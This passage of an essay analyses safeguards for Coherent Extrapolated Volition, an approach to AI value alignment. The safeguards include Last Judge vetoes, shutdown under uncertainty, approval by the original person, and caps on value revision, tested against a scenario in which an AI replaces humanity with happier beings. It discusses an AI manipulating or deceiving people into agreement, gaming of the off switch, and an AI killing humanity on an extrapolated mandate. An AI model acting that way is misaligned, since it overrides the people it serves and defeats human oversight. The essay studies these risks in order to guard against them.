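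He gives no formula for this. Suppose each unit of distance halves the force of a demand but reduces the force of a warning by only 10%. At ten units, a demand keeps about 0.1% of its force (0.5^10) and a warning about 35% (0.9^10).

This safeguard works best against repeated revision, since each revision tends to take Fred further from his current values. It does less against the demand for consistency, because the argument that leads from a hundred good lives to a hundred thousand poor ones fits on a page, and Fred can follow every step and still hate the conclusion. It might also do little against a moral truth he would hate, which could be just as easy to explain.

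Most of the moral growth this safeguard prevents would require people to do something new. Yudkowsky's candidates for future crimes, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages, are practices to stop, so the AI could act against them even if people recognized them as wrong only after fairly long extrapolation. If people extrapolated that far discovered a duty to rescue wild animals from hunger and disease, that duty would have very little force.

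The unequal weighting is also not a fixed part of the starting process. Yudkowsky came to regard it as "auxiliary", meaning a possible feature of a later world that people might like to live in, because it might make better rules too hard to adopt. He allowed that it might still appear at the start. If nearly all extrapolated people made the same mistake, they might therefore be able to repeal the rule meant to restrain them.

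Yudkowsky proposes a different response to chaos, his word for the combined effect of spread and muddle. When there is too much of it, a young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. If the only unpredictable thing is humanity's future course, the AI should keep options open until living people decide.

This is a good defence against path dependence, because values that vary with the order of arguments have a wide spread. It also catches inconsistencies that extrapolation fails to resolve. But it can't catch a conclusion that everyone reaches however their values are extrapolated, such as a single horrifying moral truth. Another drawback is that moral progress often involves a period of bitter disagreement. If Americans in 1850 had still disagreed about slavery after extrapolation, an AI that didn't intervene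 would have left it in place.

Yudkowsky also guesses that extrapolated people would want only emergency first aid for civilisation, not an AI that decides their future. The AI would then look for something acceptable across the range of likely wishes instead of the best possible outcome. That would exclude most grand schemes, but it offers no protection if his guess is wrong.

### One bit from a Last Judge

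The Last Judge sees the predicted outcome before the AI starts and can only approve or reject it. Yudkowsky wouldn't let the judge ask for changes, because that would let one person design the future for everyone else. He would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded for the role, though he was unsure whether a finished theory of safe AI would call for a judge at all.

If the judge says no, the programmers may define extrapolation differently and try again. By rejecting enough versions, they could use the off switch to get the future they wanted. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Sixteen tries would amount to four bits.

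More tries also give a bad design more chances to pass. Arbital warns that whichever version passed after a dozen attempts would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose every version is disastrous and the judge fails to notice 10% of the time. The judge would then approve a disastrous version 27% of the time if allowed three tries, and 81% of the time if allowed sixteen.

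Looking even once lets the builders catch errors, but it also tempts them to overrule results they merely dislike, and the simulated future might contain something that takes over the mind of whoever looks at it. Arbital suggests putting a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the builders learn only that answer.

The judge looks at the outcome, so it doesn't matter which process produced that outcome. But he will also block any growth that he can't accept when he first sees it. On the illustrative figures for Fred's horror, a judge who vetoes everything that horrifies him stops 18 failures and 24 successes in every 100 extrapolations. If he vetoes only when he has a considered moral objection, he stops just four successes but lets eight failures through.

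Those decisions may be very hard. Yudkowsky imagines extrapolated people deciding to let infants develop in their own way, even if the infants never become recognisably human. The judge would see the bereft parents, read the wise philosophical justifications, and then have to choose. Yudkowsky thinks that if he wrote down ten questions like this, he would get at least one wrong.

A wiser judge might do better, so designers might want to extrapolate the judge as well. Arbital proposes something like this for the case where most people turn out to be selfish. The AI extrapolates everyone, then the people who contributed to the project, who can only approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down safely. But the contributors who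 vote have also been extrapolated, so whatever removed everyone else's horror may have removed theirs.

Thomas Cederborg, who raised the case of the tortured heretics, develops this objection in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. He imagines that designers extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is. The resulting judge knows that it did not come from a human, feels uncomfortable about vetoing a human project, and approves a launch that will hurt Steve. Requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that produced him could make matters worse, because it would favour someone like "Dave", who approves of any procedure that produces Dave, and exclude judges who had noticed a flaw in the procedure.

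Cederborg adds that builders who fear a rival might disable a switch that keeps blocking them. He doesn't think this makes the switch useless. Like a seatbelt, it is useful as long as people don't assume it makes every failure harmless.

### Letting the original person decide

Readers of Armstrong's story about the seven Armstrongs suggested ways to give the original person more control. In one, Armstrong 2 would plead his case to Armstrong 1, and the AI would move on to Armstrong 3 only if Armstrong 1 accepted it. The AI would never delete Armstrong 1 and would check later selves against him. If he judges every later self, many small revisions can't take him further than he is willing to go. For instance, if he tolerates selves up to three units away, as in the earlier example, the series stops at Armstrong 4 instead of Armstrong 7.

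A stricter version treats each change of values as an action by the AI. Before making a change, the AI works out all its consequences, including later changes. If Armstrong 1 would hate where the changes lead, the AI doesn't make the first one. This protects him completely from Armstrong 7, but it may deny him the modest increase in kindness he originally wanted.

Requiring the original person to approve each step of the extrapolation can stop a horrifying moral discovery or a demand for consistency from changing his values, but only when he sees what he is giving up. It also prevents any growth that he would still refuse after hearing the case for it.

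Another reader proposed skipping the intermediate approvals. The AI would simulate an argument between the first and last selves and adopt the last self's values only if the first was convinced. If Armstrong 1 accepted the values of Armstrong 4 but not those of Armstrong 7, the extrapolation would stop at Armstrong 4. This would expose bad steps, such as inferring equal value from blurred boundaries, and would still allow a true moral discovery if the original person could appreciate the evidence.

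But the AI has to know what counts as convincing someone. Another participant asked whether hypnosis, brainwashing and clever manipulation would count, and imagined that Armstrong 7's society might consider hypnosis an ethical and efficient way to talk to lesser beings. The proposer answered that neither self could use a method that the other, knowing all the facts, would regard as brainwashing or unfair manipulation.

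The phrase "all the facts" is a problem for that answer. If Armstrong 1 must know literally every fact, he has to know how the argument goes and what it does to him, so giving him the facts is much the same as putting him through the argument. If he needs only the morally relevant facts, the AI must already know which facts those are. As the critic pointed out, an AI that knew how every feature of every action mattered morally would not need CEV.

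The proposer then suggested restricting the two selves to text, and to "if–then" statements with probabilities attached. That would prevent some tricks, but AI systems have already out-persuaded champion debaters using only text. The AI also can't rule out manipulation by checking whether the original person is satisfied at the end. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system that respects people's agency and one that gets agreement by shaping what they want can both satisfy people's expressed preferences. Designers therefore need an account of manipulation from some other source before they run the test.

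The argument test can also fail by letting people reject too many arguments. In one version, each self follows his own rules of proper argument. Suppose the original person is a racist whose rules are to dismiss testimony from Black people and to regard anyone who disagrees with him as corrupt. He can then reject every argument against his racism or against the rules themselves. If the designers replace his rules with better ones, he is no longer the one who decides. The proposer accepted that such a person's extrapolation might never lead away from racism.

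A simpler remedy is to cap the number of revisions between the original and extrapolated selves at two or three. If each revision preserves 95% of what a person cares about, three preserve about 86%. But revisions have no standard size, and learning everything the AI knows could change Fred more in one step than fifty small adjustments would. The cap therefore prevents drift over many stages, but not a large change from a single moral discovery or demand for consistency. It would also stop good changes that need many stages, as when people extend rights to one group after another. Its proposer would let the capped self raise the limit later, which would allow more of these good changes but also let a revised self authorise further revisions.

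Armstrong's own rule, that initial values prevail in a large conflict, can stop all three processes because it depends only on how far the final values are from the initial ones. Its drawback is greatest for people with terrible values, because it blocks the large corrections they need.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models AI assistants that keep learning what their users value. The more strongly the assistants held to past preferences, the worse off the population was across a range of conditions, though faster updating might offset some of the damage. The paper also draws on L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which can change a person's values substantially. An assistant that serves only a user's present values might steer the user away from such experiences. The model doesn't cover anything as drastic as Armstrong 7, and its results depend on how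 it measures welfare, but it suggests that holding people to old values has a downside even when nobody's values are terrible.

### Protecting some convictions in advance

Fred could decide beforehand which of his values are open to revision. One moral anti-realist describes two strategies for reflection at opposite ends of a spectrum. The open-minded strategy is to learn as much as possible before committing to anything, while the conservative strategy is to treat certain opinions as convictions and guard them against drift. A person can be conservative about some questions and open-minded about others, so Fred might protect his love for his daughter but let the extrapolation change his mind about animals or punishment.

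On this account neither strategy is better in general, and the extremes suit almost nobody. Even an open-minded person must eventually commit to something, or the reflection will never produce an answer. If moral realism is true, he should commit when the right answer becomes clear. If it is false, several answers may be equally defensible, and someone who waits for one to stand out may end up with values too indefinite to guide him. He has also already chosen to trust the procedure more than his present intuitions. If he reflects in safety and comfort, he may come to care more about perfecting a future utopia than about injustices that used to seem urgent.

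An AI that respected such convictions would block all three processes, but only in the areas Fred had protected. This would also prevent any growth he needed in those areas. For example, a racist could choose to protect his racism. Under the account, people should form convictions early only if they have a good grasp of the alternatives, which most racists lack, but the racist himself would decide whether he had it.

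Designers could also set some limits on everyone's behalf. *Position* would not let even extrapolated people override honesty and lawfulness. It argues that almost any set of goals is easier to achieve with accurate information, honest dealing and predictable rules, so designers can require these without guessing humanity's final values. These limits would prevent an AI from deceiving people into a horrifying future, but they could also make it obey unjust laws. An AI that obeyed American law in 1850 might have had to help return escaped slaves to their owners.

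Yudkowsky refused to write a Bill of Rights into the starting process because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would include a Bill of Rights in whatever process came next, and might make it binding forever, even on later generations who had changed their minds. But that leaves the choice of rights to extrapolated humanity, whose judgement is in question.

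Cederborg proposes a narrower limit in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would act on a preference about Steve only if the preference expressed concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. This rules out a wish to torture him, however anyone arrived at it. It might also rule out some just wishes, such as the wish that a slave owner should lose his slaves. That wish is partly about the owner, who would neither benefit nor approve. To count it, designers would have to treat it as a wish about the slaves, and they would need a rule for deciding such cases.

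### Growth in small steps

Several recent papers try to separate good changes in values from bad ones, instead of limiting change in general. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when the people an AI learns from change their minds, which moral preferences it should follow depends on why they changed. If people have formed better-considered preferences, the AI could give their recent answers more weight. If their answers merely fluctuate, it should use methods that tolerate noise. A designer who saw Fred's values shift during an extrapolation would also need to know why they shifted, which can't be learned from the size of the shift.

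*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more specific test. An AI could accept a new value only if it were a demonstrable, stepwise improvement on an older one from the point of view of the person who holds it. The new value might repair an error or omission, or clarify how to handle a conflict between two older values. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect, which would help them tell when each should come first.

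In one project that Edelman and colleagues describe, a language model prompts this kind of reflection by interviewing people about how ChatGPT should respond to, for example, a Christian girl considering an abortion. It encourages them to move past slogans and say what they would pay attention to in deciding. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

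The test would catch changes caused by pressure or manipulation, if the AI could tell that the person saw no real improvement. It would also have stopped Armstrong 6, since valuing everything doesn't correct any error in valuing some things. But a new value only has to improve on an earlier one in the judgement of the person who now holds the new value. The Armstrong who weighs creatures by their sentience could reach a world of insects through a series of such improvements. If the test also required the original person's endorsement, it would block growth that he could recognise as an improvement only afterwards.

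### Replacing humanity with happier beings

Suppose Fred's extrapolated self concludes that humanity should give way to happier beings. He reaches this conclusion in three steps:

1. Everyone's happiness matters equally, so he should not favour his daughter.
2. The happiness of beings who don't exist yet matters as much as that of people who do.
3. The AI should use the available resources to produce as much happiness as possible.

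Ten billion people live at a welfare level of 10, and the same resources would support ten billion artificial beings at 50. Replacing humanity would raise total welfare from 100 billion to 500 billion, so the extrapolated Fred wants the AI to kill everyone painlessly and create the new beings. Nearly all other extrapolated people agree, without spread or muddle. The original Fred understands the argument and reluctantly accepts its first step, but he rejects the second and is horrified by the conclusion.

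| Safeguard | What happens to the replacement | If the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal weighting of yes and no | The demand loses some force, but near-unanimity may carry it or repeal the rule | An error if the demand fails |
| Shutdown under chaos | It goes ahead, because there is no chaos | No error |
| Last Judge, an ordinary person | The judge almost certainly says no | An error, but the builders can try again |
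| Last Judge, extrapolated | The judge probably says yes | No error |
| Approval by steps | The original Fred stops at step 2, but if each self approves the next, it goes ahead | An error for as long as he refuses |
| Argument test | It fails unless the last self convinces the original Fred | An error if he is too stubborn |
| Cap on steps | A cap of two stops it and a cap of three does not | An error until someone raises the cap |
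| Initial values prevail | They block it, because the conflict is so large | A permanent error |
| Protected convictions | They block it if Fred protected human survival | A permanent error unless he reconsiders |
| Floor of honesty and lawfulness | It fails while killing people is illegal, and the AI can't hide the plan | An error for as long as the law stands |
| Cederborg's rule | It fails if the original people must approve, but not if their extrapolated selves can | An error for as long as they refuse |
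| Stepwise improvement | It fails at step 2 if the original Fred must see an improvement | An error for as long as he sees none |

In Fred's case alone, every safeguard that gives the original person a say prevents the replacement, while most that leave the decision to extrapolated people allow it. Under CEV, protecting only Fred would remove only his vote, so these safeguards would save humanity only if they applied to most people.

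A gentler plan, in which the AI lets everyone live out a full life but prevents them from having children, might get past some of these safeguards. A judge or a legislature might object less because nobody would die early. The extrapolated selves could also present the plan as a warning, "don't create less happy beings", so that it only has to meet the lower standard for saying no. Yudkowsky's rule partly guards against this, since ruling out nearly every future that contains humans takes far more agreement than ruling out a narrow range of them.

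Whether stopping the replacement would be a mistake depends on what makes the conclusion behind it true. If a robust realist is right that humanity has a duty to make way, stopping it would be an enormous moral mistake. But replacing humanity might be best without being a duty, and then humanity could refuse.

According to Arbital's theory, stopping the replacement would be a mistake by Fred's own standard if the AI had extrapolated his values correctly. An anti-realist who treats present values as authoritative would disagree, because the original Fred understands the plan and still rejects it.

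Even for a realist, the loss from a safeguard depends on how long it holds. If the happier beings could flourish for a billion years, waiting a thousand years to check the argument would lose about a millionth of the benefit. A Last Judge's veto might cause only a delay like this, but a rule that initial values always prevail could lose the whole benefit. If the conclusion is false and the AI acts on it, no humans will be left to reverse the decision, and the beings who replace them may not regret it.
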